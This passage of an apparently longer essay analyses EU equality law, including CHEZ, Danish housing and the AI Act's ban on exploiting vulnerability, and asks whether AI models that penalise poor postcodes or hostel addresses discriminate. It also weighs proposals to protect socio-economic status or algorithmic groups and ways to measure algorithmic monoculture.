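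Nikolova is not Roma, but the Court held that Directive 2000/43 also protects people of other origins who suffer the same disadvantage alongside the targeted group.

If CHEZ had raised the meters because most of the residents were Roma, this was direct discrimination. The Court left that finding to the Bulgarian judges but identified facts that could point to it. CHEZ used the high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other cases it had claimed that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, and when the judges asked for evidence, it said the problem was common knowledge. It also treated all the residents as potential culprits, whether or not they had tampered with a meter. Once such facts raise a presumption of discrimination, the company has to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnic origin.

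If the Bulgarian judges found no direct discrimination, they would have to consider indirect discrimination. Choosing districts with a lot of tampering looks neutral, but in practice it affected Roma in much greater proportions than other people. The Court strongly suggested that CHEZ could not justify the practice.

A claim on ethnic grounds can therefore protect everyone in a disadvantaged district, including residents who do not belong to the ethnic group. This protection depends on the district's ethnic makeup. Residents of a poor district with the same ethnic mix as the rest of the town would have found the high meters just as humiliating, but Directive 2000/43 would not have protected them.

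A more recent case about Danish public housing makes the distinction clearer. Danish law singles out areas with problems such as unemployment, crime and low income if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half the residents for five years. Housing associations must then reduce the number of public family homes there, and some tenants lose their leases. This requirement does not apply to areas with comparable social problems but fewer immigrants.

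*Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its December 2025 judgment, explains that Denmark's targeting of poor areas with many immigrants could be direct or indirect ethnic discrimination, which the Danish court had to determine. Country of birth or nationality alone does not establish ethnic origin, but a rule can be ethnic discrimination even if it affects several ethnic groups. People in equally poor areas with fewer immigrants are only a comparison group in the case. If Denmark had targeted every poor area, the tenants would have lost their best argument for direct discrimination, but they could still have argued indirect discrimination if the measure particularly disadvantaged some ethnic groups.

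*CHEZ* also complicates the hostel case. The woman's ethnic origin and health did not affect her score, but indirect discrimination does not require that they did. If ethnic minorities or disabled people are heavily overrepresented in her country's homeless hostels, marking down hostel addresses could be indirect discrimination. She might benefit from the ruling even if she belongs to neither group, although it is uncertain how far the Court would extend this protection for disability. Marking down hostel addresses is clearly lawful under EU law only if hostel residents resemble the rest of the population in ethnicity and disability, or if the agency can justify it.

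### A loan application from a poor postcode

Suppose a bank uses a language model to score loan applications, and the model takes points off if the applicant's postcode is in a poor district. Loans are services available to the public, so the directives on ethnic origin and sex apply. As the table shows, no directive covers disability or age in this field. Men and women live in poor districts in roughly equal numbers, so applicants would have to base a claim on ethnic origin.

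The first step is to ask whether the criterion is neutral on its face. In *CHEZ*, the Court defined this as relying on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". A postcode normally meets this definition. It might not if nearly everyone in the postcode belonged to one ethnic group and hardly anyone elsewhere did, or if the bank used it to avoid that group. Using it would then be direct discrimination.

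Direct and indirect discrimination are harder to tell apart when the bank uses a language model. The model may have learned people's contempt for a district from its training text, and that contempt may have begun with the ethnic origin of the residents. Direct discrimination does not require intent, as *It's complicated* points out, so the bank could have discriminated directly without meaning to. The European Commission uses postcodes as an example of a proxy for ethnic origin, and acknowledges that it can be difficult to tell whether an algorithm discriminates directly or indirectly.

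The second step is to compare groups. In a hypothetical town, 10,000 people apply for loans, and 2,000 of them belong to an ethnic minority. Of these 2,000, 1,400 (70%) live in the poor postcodes, compared with 800 (10%) of the other 8,000. The model therefore penalises minority applicants seven times as often. EU law has no fixed numerical threshold, and the disadvantage need not be especially serious, but a difference this large should be enough. As in *CHEZ*, the 800 other applicants in the poor postcodes could also benefit from a finding of discrimination.

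In a second town with the same numbers of applicants, the minority is spread evenly across districts. The model penalises 440 minority applicants and 1,760 others, which is 22% of each group. It marks down 2,200 people for living in poor districts, as many as in the first town. But there is no indirect ethnic discrimination, so Directive 2000/43 does not require the bank to justify anything.

In the first town, the bank has to justify the penalty. Avoiding loans that people will not repay is a legitimate aim, but the bank must provide evidence that the problem is real and then show that the penalty helps. If applicants from the poor postcodes repay as often as others with similar incomes, the penalty serves no purpose and the defence fails.

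Even a useful penalty must be necessary. If the bank could predict repayment about as well from income and past debts, it should use those instead. If dropping the postcode would raise the share of bad loans only from 4% to 4.1%, the bank would struggle to argue that the penalty is necessary. If the share would rise to 7%, the bank would have a better case, but the judges would still have to consider whether the harm to the residents was disproportionate. In *CHEZ*, the fact that most of the residents had done nothing wrong counted against the company. Similarly, most people in a poor postcode presumably repay their loans.

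A bank that bought the model may have none of these figures. It did not choose the postcode as a criterion and may not know that the model uses it.

The applicants must also establish facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof moves to the bank, and a rejection alone is weak evidence. According to the European Commission, sixteen Member States accept "situation testing", in which pairs of testers differ in a single characteristic. Courts can also consider statistics where national rules allow it, and a bank's refusal to disclose information must not defeat the purpose of the directive.

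Consumer loans are a special case because the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, prohibits discrimination in lending on any ground mentioned in Article 21 of the Charter. *It's complicated* leaves such sector-specific laws aside. Under the directive, even private lenders may not discriminate against customers because of their social origin or property. They may still offer different conditions for objective reasons, such as low income. A prejudice against a postcode is harder to justify, so even applicants in the second town might have a claim. The directive covers only consumer credit, so a shopkeeper there who wanted a business loan would have no claim under it.

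### A provider that decides nothing about the applicant

Suppose the model's provider finds the postcode penalty in its own tests, before any bank has used the model, and the average gap is one point out of ten. Is the penalty illegal?

The provider cannot tell from the gap whether there is illegal discrimination. It does not know whether customers will use the model for loans, job applications or restaurant recommendations, or in which of the two towns they will use it. Above all, it does not know the bank's justification, which depends on repayment records the bank may not have collected yet and on alternatives only the bank can try. Almost everything *CHEZ* requires a respondent to prove concerns the respondent's own aims and circumstances.

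The provider is also an unlikely defendant because it neither refuses the loan nor sets the bank's lending policy. The directives treat an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. According to the European Commission, both the person who gives the instruction and the person who follows it can be liable in 20 Member States. But a low score is not obviously an instruction, and seven Member States require a hierarchical relationship between the two people, which a provider and a bank do not have. Experts found only 23 cases between 2002 and 2025 on instructions to discriminate, so there is little case law to settle the question.

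A provider that sells a chatbot directly to consumers, however, is itself supplying a service. If the chatbot gave worse help to people with Roma names, the provider would have trouble arguing that someone else had made the decision.

Direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin is also the easiest kind for a provider to recognise in advance, because the provider does not need to know much about the employer. If the model gives the same CV a lower score under a Roma name, the result will be illegal in nearly any recruitment process. The law allows only narrow exceptions, such as genuine requirements of the job and measures to compensate for past disadvantage.

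Age discrimination is harder to judge because the law allows more justifications for treating people differently by age. In 2023 the Court of Justice accepted in principle that a 28-year-old disabled person could look for a personal assistant aged between 18 and 30, if this was necessary to protect the disabled person's rights. A model that prefers younger applicants might therefore be legal in that search but illegal when hiring for an ordinary warehouse job.

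Providers can learn little from past cases about algorithms. When the European Commission consulted the Member States for its 2026 review, only the Netherlands reported that a court or equality body had dealt with algorithmic discrimination, and governments had almost no experience of testing algorithms for bias.

A provider could still estimate the risk of illegal discrimination without deciding each case. For the most likely uses, such as lending and recruitment, it could combine its test results with population data from several European cities to identify where a postcode penalty would fall mainly on an ethnic minority. It would have to guess which penalties banks could justify.

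## Socio-economic status and vulnerability

Any law or code that protects people who seem poor has to define who they are. Socio-economic status, disadvantage, poverty and vulnerability each cover a different set of people, but people in the dispute over the Code use the terms almost interchangeably.

### Four answers for one warehouse supervisor

Pavel supervises a warehouse, lives alone and takes home €1,500 a month in a country where the median is €2,400. He left school at 16, rents a flat on a run-down estate and owes €20,000 on his credit cards.

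Socio-economic status is a position on a scale, so everyone has one. A ban on discrimination by status would be what lawyers call symmetric, because it would protect Pavel but also a surgeon whom a landlord turned away for being too posh.

A ban based on disadvantage is asymmetric because it protects only people near the bottom of the socio-economic scale. It would exclude the surgeon but probably cover Pavel, because of his schooling and address. Someone would still have to decide which features count as disadvantage.

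Poverty usually means having an income below a set line. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Policy Statement on Socio-Economic Status as a ground of discrimination* (2024) uses a common measure, under which people are at risk of poverty if their disposable income, adjusted for household size, is less than 60% of the median. In Pavel's country the line is €1,440, so he misses it by €60.

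Vulnerability depends on the harm in question. Pavel's debts make him an easy target for a lender with terrible terms, but his steady job protects him if a model gives him a bad score when he applies for another. The surgeon would be vulnerable to the same lender if he had gambled away his savings.

The woman in the homeless hostel fits all four descriptions, and cases like hers may be why the debate so often ignores the differences between them. Pavel's case shows why a poverty line is a bad way to define discrimination. His application includes his housing estate and schooling but not his pay, so a model may mark him down just as it would a neighbour who earns €100 less. South Africa's equality legislation addresses this by including a "perceived condition" of disadvantage in its definition of socio-economic status.

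The choice between "status" and "disadvantage" also has practical consequences. *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage* (De Schutter, 2022), a report by the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, favours "disadvantage" because it would not discourage governments from placing extra burdens on the rich to reduce inequality. The Irish equality body also recommends a ban that protects only disadvantaged people. A model's provider would have to test whether the model marks down hostel residents under either term, but would have to run the same test for graduates of expensive private schools only under "status".

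### The case for a new protected characteristic

De Schutter begins with evidence that people treat the poor worse even when poverty is irrelevant. In a French experiment similar to the hostel case, testers sent employers CVs with signs of poverty, such as an address in a temporary housing shelter or a previous job in a social enterprise. They found a net discrimination rate of 30% against these candidates. Such a rate normally subtracts the cases in which employers preferred the candidate who seemed poor. In the Netherlands, teachers gave poorer pupils lower recommendations for secondary school, relative to their test results, than they gave richer pupils.

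Existing equality law helps some poorer people, because women, ethnic minorities and disabled people are often poorer than others. De Schutter calls gaps between such groups "horizontal" inequalities and gaps between income levels "vertical" ones. Where the two overlap only weakly, laws against ethnic or sex discrimination do little to reduce vertical inequalities.

He also rejects the argument that competition will eventually punish prejudiced employers. Turning away a capable applicant can be profitable if customers expect staff with the "right" accent and manners. Employers also copy each other. Some see a long spell of unemployment and assume that other employers rejected the applicant for good reason. Rejections can therefore multiply without any shared software, although a shared model would presumably make this worse.

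Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, similarly concludes that many people who suffer discrimination remain unprotected, even though some countries' lists of protected grounds go far beyond the EU's. For its 2021 report, *Expanding the List of Protected Grounds within Anti-Discrimination Law in the EU*, Ganty and Benito Sanchez reviewed case law and research and surveyed and interviewed equality bodies. They studied socio-economic disadvantage, health status and gender identity.

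The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission draws on this work to argue that no other characteristic can substitute for socio-economic status where the law omits it. The Commission has received complaints through its helpline about socio-economic discrimination in education, employment, insurance and banking, but could not act on any of them.

This evidence shows more clearly that the prejudice exists than that a legal ban reduces it. Helpline complaints show that people feel wronged, but a ban might change how employers explain their decisions more than the decisions themselves. The experience of countries that already have such laws could help show whether a ban works.

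### France, Belgium and Ireland

Roy and Papadopoulos, citing a 2019 review, report that 10 of the 27 EU countries include characteristics related to socio-economic status in their equality laws. The Irish equality body lists 13 countries, drawing on a later review, but its list includes looser matches such as "ancestry" in Portugal.

In 2016, after museum guards had expelled a poor family because of their smell, France prohibited discrimination based on "particular vulnerability" resulting from a person's economic situation, if that vulnerability is "apparent or known" to whoever discriminates. Such discrimination is a criminal offence, and the Labour Code also prohibits it. De Schutter reports that France's rights ombudsman has used the law against a school canteen that served a different meal to children whose parents had not paid. The ombudsman also used it against a mayor who refused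 to enrol children from an informal settlement. In 2020 economic vulnerability was the seventh most common ground in complaints to the ombudsman.

Belgium protects people from discrimination based on wealth and social origin. Its equality body, Unia, handled 184 complaints about wealth in 2020, up from 76 in 2015. This made wealth the fourth most common ground for complaints to Unia, though a separate body handles sex discrimination. According to the Irish equality body, similar protections have been less successful in other countries. People in Greece rarely bring claims based on "social status", while people in Bulgaria often do but rarely win.

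Ireland has only a narrow ban on socio-economic discrimination. Since 2016, landlords there have had to treat people who receive rent supplements, housing assistance or other welfare payments the same as anyone else. Between 2016 and 2020, the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears such complaints, decided 138 cases on this ground, but only 14 cases about private rented housing on the nine other grounds combined. So there was clearly demand for the law, at least among tenants.

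A 2021 private member's bill would have gone much further. It defined socio-economic disadvantage by a list of circumstances that included poverty, source of income, education, "address, type of housing or homelessness" and accent, and ended with "any other similar circumstance". The list closely fits the woman in the hostel, but the bill also required membership, "other than on a temporary basis", of a socially or geographically identifiable group. The Irish equality body wanted to delete both the group requirement and the exclusion of temporary membership, since few people could easily prove that they belonged to such a group.

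The Irish government has been slower. It approved an outline of new equality legislation in November 2024, according to the Government of Ireland's *The Review of the Equality Acts*. *Add the 10th Alliance at the Oireachtas* (July 2025), by INOU, an organisation for unemployed people, noted that the outline left out socio-economic disadvantage. The government had also delayed a senator's bill on the subject by 12 months, and any new ground of discrimination would have to pass a test of its effects on small and medium-sized businesses.

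The business group Chambers Ireland has welcomed a socio-economic ground, so business opposition does not explain the whole delay. The parliamentary committee that examined the draft also welcomed the ground, according to Irish Legal News' *Oireachtas committee backs inclusion of socio-economic discrimination in equality bill*. But IHREC, the Irish equality body, complained in *Key Developments in Human Rights and Equality for Ireland*, its review of the year to August 2026, that reform had "advanced too slowly".

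These differences make the word "illegal" in the Code's early drafts harder to interpret. A hostel address arguably makes economic vulnerability apparent, so a French court might find discrimination where an Irish court could not. If "illegal" covered discrimination prohibited only by national law, a provider selling its model across the EU would have had to consider poverty, but only for some of its customers.

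### Article 5(1)(b) and the exploitation of vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on it.

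The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the prohibition down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation.
- The exploitation aims to distort a person's behaviour substantially, or has that effect.
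- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that finds people in desperate financial trouble in low-income postcodes and shows them advertisements for predatory loans. If Pavel took such a loan and lost his flat, his case would probably meet all four conditions.

"Specific" refers to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. The Act's recitals mention extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission mainly has long-term situations in mind but accepts that temporary unemployment, debt and migration status may count. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. The model of a person's phone does not count either, because it may be a clue to their income but does not place them in a vulnerable group.

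The hostel case does not meet the third condition, because a low score does not distort the woman's behaviour. The guidelines also distinguish exploitation from accidental bias, so a system that disadvantages poor people because of skewed training data does not automatically exploit them.

As an exception, the Commission also considers it exploitation when a company knows that its system "unlawfully" discriminates against people in a specific socio-economic situation, foresees significant harm and takes no corrective measures. But in a country with no law against socio-economic discrimination, a company could know about the hostel penalty and still fall outside this exception, because the discrimination might be legal.

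### Whether the ban supports a wider idea of discrimination

CDT Europe, a civil society group in Brussels that criticised the Code's first draft, argued in its comments that Article 5(1)(b) endorses a "holistic approach" to discrimination that goes beyond the currently protected characteristics.

That claims too much, because exploitation and discrimination are different wrongs and can even involve opposite treatment of the same person. The predatory lender seeks Pavel out and offers him more credit than a responsible bank would, while an employer who discriminates against him turns him away. A legislature could reasonably ban the lender's practice and still allow the employer's, just as many countries regulate payday loans but allow employers to reject people for their address.

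The opposite argument isn't very persuasive either. It holds that EU lawmakers did not intend Recital 110 to cover social and economic situation, because they named it in Article 5 but used only the word "discrimination" in the recital. However, the recital does not list any characteristics.

The article does at least show that EU lawmakers consider harm to people in a weak economic position serious enough for an outright ban, a stronger measure than a duty to assess risks. It also shows that they think companies and regulators can identify such people well enough to apply a rule backed by fines. This undermines the objection that "socio-economic" is too vague for a voluntary code.

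The guidelines may help the critics more than the article does. When the Commission describes a system whose biased training data harm socially disadvantaged people, it adds "indirect discrimination" in brackets, although no EU equality directive protects people on that ground. The Commission also writes of companies that "unlawfully discriminate" against people in a specific socio-economic situation, which suggests that discrimination against them can be lawful. Its lawyers may only have been thinking of national laws or of poverty as a proxy for ethnic origin, but the Commission evidently finds it natural to call harm to the poor "discrimination".

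### Fineman's universal vulnerability

The American legal theorist Martha Fineman would object to the idea of a vulnerable group. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), she argues that vulnerability is a "universal and constant" part of being human, because everyone has a body that can fail and depends on other people and institutions at some point. She thinks the law is wrongly based on the idea that its typical subject is an independent, fully capable adult.

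Fineman would examine how institutions distribute privilege and what support they give people, as an alternative to laws that prohibit treating a defined group worse than others. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), she adds that vulnerability is shared but takes different forms in different lives, and often leaves people in very different positions. Pavel and the surgeon are both vulnerable, but the surgeon's savings, education and professional contacts protect him from most of what could go wrong.

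The obvious objection is that a category covering everyone doesn't single out any group. An engineer who has to test a model for bias against "vulnerable people" needs to know which applications to compare, and such a category gives no basis for choosing them. A company could also claim to protect the vulnerable by improving its product for its richest customers.

Fineman could reply that she meant vulnerability as a reason to examine institutions, not as a way to select people. In the hostel case, her approach would shift attention from which group the woman belongs to towards the arrangements that make one low score so damaging: every employer uses the same model, nobody tells the woman why she was rejected, and she can't get a training place without passing through the same software. Fixing these arrangements would help her, whether or not anyone classified her as poor, and Pavel too.

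Fineman's theory is useful for deciding why a harm matters and what might reduce it, but it cannot replace a list of cases to test. The Commission's guidelines go to the other extreme by excluding loneliness because anyone might experience it. The Irish equality body's notion of "structural vulnerability" lies between the two. It identifies groups that are especially exposed to violations of their rights, but attributes this exposure to political, economic and social structures rather than to people's own traits.

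### Status changes over a life

A common objection to a socio-economic ground is that people can stop being poor, whereas they cannot change their ethnic origin. On this view, equality law should protect people from disadvantages they can do nothing about.

But EU law already protects characteristics that can change, such as age, religion and some disabilities. De Schutter concedes that poverty is not a fixed identity but describes it as a trap that is hard to escape. His earlier report for the United Nations found that having poor parents greatly reduces people's chances as adults. Discrimination is part of the trap, because people who are refused jobs for being poor will find it hard to escape poverty.

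The objection has more force against permanent labels. If a law protected everyone who had ever been poor, it would cover some billionaires. The Irish bill instead tried to exclude short spells of hardship with the phrase "other than on a temporary basis", but this would have made applicants prove how long their disadvantage had lasted. A model that marks down a hostel address penalises the woman whether she has been there for two weeks or two years. It makes more sense to ask whether the model penalised her for a sign of disadvantage at the time.

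### Socio-economic status is hard to measure

Income, wealth, education and occupation can suggest different socio-economic statuses for the same person. A plumber may earn more than a lecturer, and a professional may receive housing assistance. The Irish equality body addresses this with a list of indicators, such as education, housing and source of income, whose meaning courts can refine over time, as they did with disability.

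That may satisfy a judge who has one applicant in front of her. An engineer who wants to test a model on thousands of people needs numbers, and Roy and Papadopoulos propose a formal criterion called Socio-Economic Parity. Its simplest version divides people into a privileged group above some threshold of wealth and an underprivileged group below it. For each sex (or other protected group) *s*, it then requires that

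|P(favourable) − P(favourable given underprivileged and *s*)| ≤ ε

Here P(favourable) is the share of all people who get a good result, such as an interview. The second term is the share among underprivileged people of one sex, and ε is the largest gap between the two the tester will tolerate. Underprivileged women and underprivileged men must each get a good result about as often as the population as a whole.

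The full version also takes effort into account. Underprivileged people who make more effort should get at least as many good results as those who make less, after a weighting that rewards effort. Among people who do not meet the standard the model is trying to predict, the privileged should not get undeserved good results more often than hard-working underprivileged people, after the same weighting. A stricter version, Conditional Socio-Economic Parity, applies these requirements within each occupation or similar category.

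Roy and Papadopoulos tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US records from which models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used investment profits as a sign of wealth and weekly working hours as a sign of effort, and counted the top 5% by investment profits as privileged. The table shows how often two models predicted a high income for women. The first was trained to treat the sexes equally within each occupation, and the second to satisfy the conditional criterion.

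| Group of women | Equal treatment of the sexes by occupation | Conditional Socio-Economic Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.85% | Not stated |
| All underprivileged | 21.94% | Not stated |
| Underprivileged with long hours | 34.98% | 56.44% |

The first model treated women and men almost equally overall but left a gap of more than 60 percentage points between richer and poorer women. A provider that tested only for sex discrimination would have missed this gap. However, part of it is unsurprising because people with large investment profits really are more likely to have high incomes.

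The improvement in the bottom row had a drawback. Among the hard-working underprivileged women who did not earn more than $50,000, the second model wrongly predicted that 47% did. That error rate might be acceptable when choosing whom to interview, but in lending it could mean giving people loans that they cannot repay.

The simple version has a more basic weakness if the threshold stays at the top 5%. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are privileged. The model selects 45 of the 50 (90%) and 228 of the other 950 (24%), so it selects 27.3% of all applicants. Leaving sex aside, the measured gap between all applicants and the underprivileged group is only 3.3 points, because nearly everyone belongs to that group. With this threshold, the gap could never exceed five points. The 950 might also include 20 people who live in hostels, and the model could reject all 20 without affecting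 the result.

Roy and Papadopoulos's definition allows a lower threshold, which would help. If the underprivileged group contained only the poorest 100 applicants, and the model selected 10% of them and 30% of the other 900, the overall selection rate would be 28%, 18 points above the group's rate.

Effort is harder to measure. If it is measured in working hours, an unemployed woman in a hostel looks lazy even if she spends all day applying for jobs, and unpaid care doesn't count. Roy and Papadopoulos stress that hours are only an example and that their criterion works with other measures, but a better measure is not easy to find.

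Evaluators can test the hostel case without data about anyone's income, by comparing pairs of applications that differ only in the address. This comparison can reveal a penalty for seeming poor, though it does not measure how poor people fare overall, which also depends on their education and experience.

### Markets sort people by ability to pay

A shop may refuse to hand over a coat to someone who can't afford it, and hardly anyone calls this discrimination. Critics worry that if socio-economic disadvantage became a protected characteristic, courts would have to decide which prices and credit checks are acceptable.

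De Schutter's best reply is that many refusals have nothing to do with ability to pay. In Philadelphia, 67% of landlords would not consider tenants with housing vouchers, even though the vouchers help pay the rent. In Argentina, a telephone company refused to install internet service for someone because their neighbourhood was a "risk zone". Courts in Quebec, where the law prohibits discrimination based on "social condition", have repeatedly ruled that landlords may not assume that people on welfare can't pay. They have applied the same principle to people with precarious work, such as freelance writers.

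Most of the market would be unaffected, because a landlord could still reject a tenant whose income would not cover the rent. The law would only require the landlord to judge this from evidence of the tenant's actual means, instead of guessing from their neighbourhood or source of income.

De Schutter also argues, more ambitiously, that governments may violate the ban on discrimination if they let prices exclude people from essentials such as water, food and health care. Critics reasonably object that deciding how much a government should spend on affordable water is a different task from deciding whether a landlord was prejudiced, and many people would rather leave such spending decisions to elected politicians. De Schutter answers that the rich have disproportionate influence over politics, citing a study of 136 countries between 1981 and 2011. That is a good reason to distrust politicians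 on this subject, but it does not show that judges would set better budgets.

The AI case doesn't depend on this argument, because the warehouse isn't selling the woman anything and her ability to pay is irrelevant to whether she can do the job. Ability to pay does matter in lending, so any definition of socio-economic discrimination would have to let banks consider income and debts.

### Poverty calls for redistribution

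If no AI model in Europe used the woman's address, she would still have no home or savings, and someone else would be rejected for the warehouse job instead. Critics on the left might reasonably prefer higher benefits and more public housing to making socio-economic status another protected characteristic.

Ringelheim and Ganty (2023) describe a related criticism of anti-discrimination law as a whole. Some supporters of state intervention argue that governments should worry at least as much about social class as about inequalities between groups defined by sex, ethnic origin or religion. But this is not clearly an argument against making socio-economic status a protected ground, because governments could respond by redistributing more, adding class to equality law, or both.

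De Schutter recommends both redistribution and a ban on socio-economic discrimination. He argues that redistribution partly depends on equal treatment, because people who expect officials to humiliate them often don't claim benefits they are entitled to. An asymmetric ban, which protects only disadvantaged people, also prevents rich people from using equality law to attack progressive taxes.

The objection is therefore right that a ban can achieve little by itself, but that is no reason to tolerate the discrimination in the meantime. This is especially true for a model's provider, which cannot raise benefits or build housing but can check whether its model marks people down for living in a hostel and try to prevent this.

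## Groups and exclusions that no list of characteristics names

Suppose a staffing agency's software takes a point off anyone who applies using the Safari web browser. An applicant who loses a job this way is no better off than one who loses it for giving a hostel as their address. But no equality law protects Safari users, and adding poverty to the list of protected characteristics would not help them. A category of "illegal discrimination" would leave them out, and so would almost any list of characteristics a drafter might write.

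Some scholars think the law should protect people even when no list of protected characteristics covers them. Others think that excluding these people isn't discrimination, or that it becomes serious only when many employers use the same software.

### Wachter's argument for algorithmic groups

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that the law should protect "algorithmic groups", people whom a computer treats alike because of a pattern in their data. Some of these groups have ordinary names, such as dog owners, video gamers and single parents. Others mean nothing to a human observer, such as people who click around a website in a similar way or whose photos share certain pixels. Wachter sets aside groups that largely coincide with a protected one, because existing law on proxies can deal with those.

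Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Algorithms sort people into groups that equality law does not protect, and the members often don't know that they belong to them.
2. Membership can cost people jobs, loans, education and housing, which are the same goods that protected groups lose through discrimination.
3. Equality law exists to secure access to these goods, because people need them to plan and lead their own lives.
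4. Nobody can plan around a criterion they cannot control, and people usually cannot control the criteria that algorithms use.
5. The law should therefore treat such criteria like age and other characteristics that people cannot change, and accept them only with a good justification.

The third step is the most disputable. Wachter shows that the usual reasons for protecting a group do not apply here. Dog owners have no history of oppression, a bank that rates them lower does not think them inferior, and an algorithm may form a group one week and drop it the next. She argues instead that theories based on equality, liberty and dignity share a concern for access to basic goods. But consumer law, education law and data protection law also protect that access, so the shared concern does not show that equality law is the right tool.

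The fourth step introduces her new idea, "artificial immutability". People may have no practical control over a characteristic they could in principle change, for any of five reasons. They may not know that it counts. The company may tell them only something vague, such as that their "online behaviour" matters. The criterion may change as the model learns. The data may come from things they do without noticing or choosing, such as eye movements in a video interview. Or the group may correspond to no human concept, so they could not understand it even if someone tried to explain.

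### Testing the argument on a web browser

Wachter reports that job applicants do better with Chrome than with a default browser such as Safari or Internet Explorer. She takes this from a 2014 law article that cites a 2013 magazine article, so it is weak evidence about hiring software today. It is still a good test of her theory because the choice of browser is such a trivial criterion.

The first step of the argument holds, since Safari users have no legal protection and would not guess that their browser mattered. The second step holds only in part, because if one agency disfavors Safari users, they lose a chance at that agency's jobs but not access to work in general.

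The fourth step is weaker still, because applicants lack control only while the agency keeps the rule secret or keeps changing it. People know what a browser is and can install another one in a few minutes. Wachter argues that transparency generally won't solve the problem, and she is right about eye movements, which most people could not correct even if they knew the rule. But disclosing the browser rule would solve it, because applicants would all switch to Chrome and the criterion would stop predicting anything.

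The theory may also count too much as discrimination. A human interviewer who marks down candidates for limp handshakes uses a secret and unstable criterion too, and few lawyers would call that discrimination. Wachter leaves open when using such a criterion is justified. Elsewhere she proposes a "right to reasonable inferences", under which a company would have to show in advance that its data are acceptable, relevant and reliable. That seems a sensible requirement for anyone who makes important decisions about people, and it applies whether or not those people form a group.

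A criterion that seems trivial may also turn out to matter. The woman in the hostel might apply from a computer in a public library, which has only the default browser. If many poor applicants do the same, penalising people who use that browser partly penalises them for being poor. Wachter includes poor people among her algorithmic groups, alongside dog owners and video gamers, but the differences between these groups are important. Landlords, teachers and employers treated people worse for seeming poor long before they had computers, whereas people have never had much trouble for using a browser such as Safari.

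### Salient groups and lasting disadvantage

That difference is central to a rival view of what discrimination is. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, points out that to discriminate, in the broadest sense, is to differentiate, which is not wrong in itself. The kind that is often wrong is differentiating between people because they belong to different socially salient groups. A group is salient, roughly, if believing that someone belongs to it affects how people treat them in many parts of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard accounts include such a condition.

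The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan puts more weight on disadvantage. As Wachter describes his theory, discrimination law should reduce "pervasive, abiding, and substantial" disadvantage between groups whose defining trait is either morally irrelevant or valuable. Members don't need to share a culture or even know that they belong to the group. Khaitan would consider protecting unattractive people, because they do worse in many areas of life, but not people with a particular eye colour, because they face no such disadvantage.

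Both accounts explain why discrimination might deserve a law of its own. A Roma tenant turned away by one landlord is likely to meet the same prejudice from the next landlord, an employer and perhaps her children's school, and each refusal makes the others worse. If a program gives someone a lower score for using Safari, she can expect normal treatment everywhere else. She may fairly complain that the agency was careless or foolish, but under both accounts any wrong she has suffered is of a different kind.

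The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, whom Wachter also discusses, rejects this restriction. He thinks an employer who hires by hair colour discriminates whether or not hair colour matters in society, though such discrimination may not always be wrongful. The United States prohibits employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, even though people at genetic risk of disease were not a traditionally stigmatised group. Legislators apparently thought it would be a mistake to wait for a long history of mistreatment. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) treats as an open question whether the concept of discrimination should cover only particular groups.

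Wachter accepts that a group with an ordinary name could gain protection if its members began to suffer lasting disadvantage. Such protection would come too late for the first victims, and it would not help if the members never found out what they had in common.

In the dispute over the Code, the salience and disadvantage accounts are more useful to the critics than Wachter's theory. Poverty affects how people treat each other almost everywhere, and the disadvantage lasts. Someone with a fairly traditional view of discrimination could therefore include the woman in the hostel without having to include users of every browser. Wachter's theory would protect more people, but it needs a more controversial argument.

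### When an arbitrary rule leaves nowhere else to apply

An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being silly. Does he wrong the people he turns away?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that the shoelace employer does not wrong applicants by choosing arbitrarily. They call a decision arbitrary if its method serves the decider's own aims badly. The employer will probably end up with worse staff, but he does not owe it to applicants to run his business well. He would wrong them if he rejected them for their race or broke a promise about how he would choose, but the wrong would then be the racism or the broken promise, not the arbitrariness.

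Their answer changes when many employers use the same program instead of each following its own quirks. Suppose the program rates graduates of a certain small college as bad employees because the few in its training data happened to do badly. A graduate rejected by one employer could normally try another, but if every employer uses the program, she has nowhere else to try. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on arbitrariness in machine learning, calls this worry the "algorithmic leviathan", in which a whole sector settles on a single outcome.

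Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from so many opportunities needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. A rule that does predict good work has some justification, but a small gain in productivity for each employer might not justify keeping a person out of work altogether. The harm also depends on what people lose, so a shared rule that shuts people out of jobs or loans is worse than one that shuts them out of dating apps.

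This argument applies even if the excluded people do not form a group. Creel and Hellman would still object if a single applicant with an odd combination of features got the same unfair rejection everywhere. A program could also pass the standard tests of fairness between men and women, or between ethnic groups, and keep misjudging the same individuals.

### How to measure rejection by everyone

The state in which many deciders rely on the same or similar algorithms has the name "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) mentions the common concern that it could lock particular applicants out of a market. A year later Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this effect, which they call outcome homogenisation. For *k* employers who each consider every applicant, the measure is

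H = (share of applicants whom all *k* employers reject) ÷ (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ)

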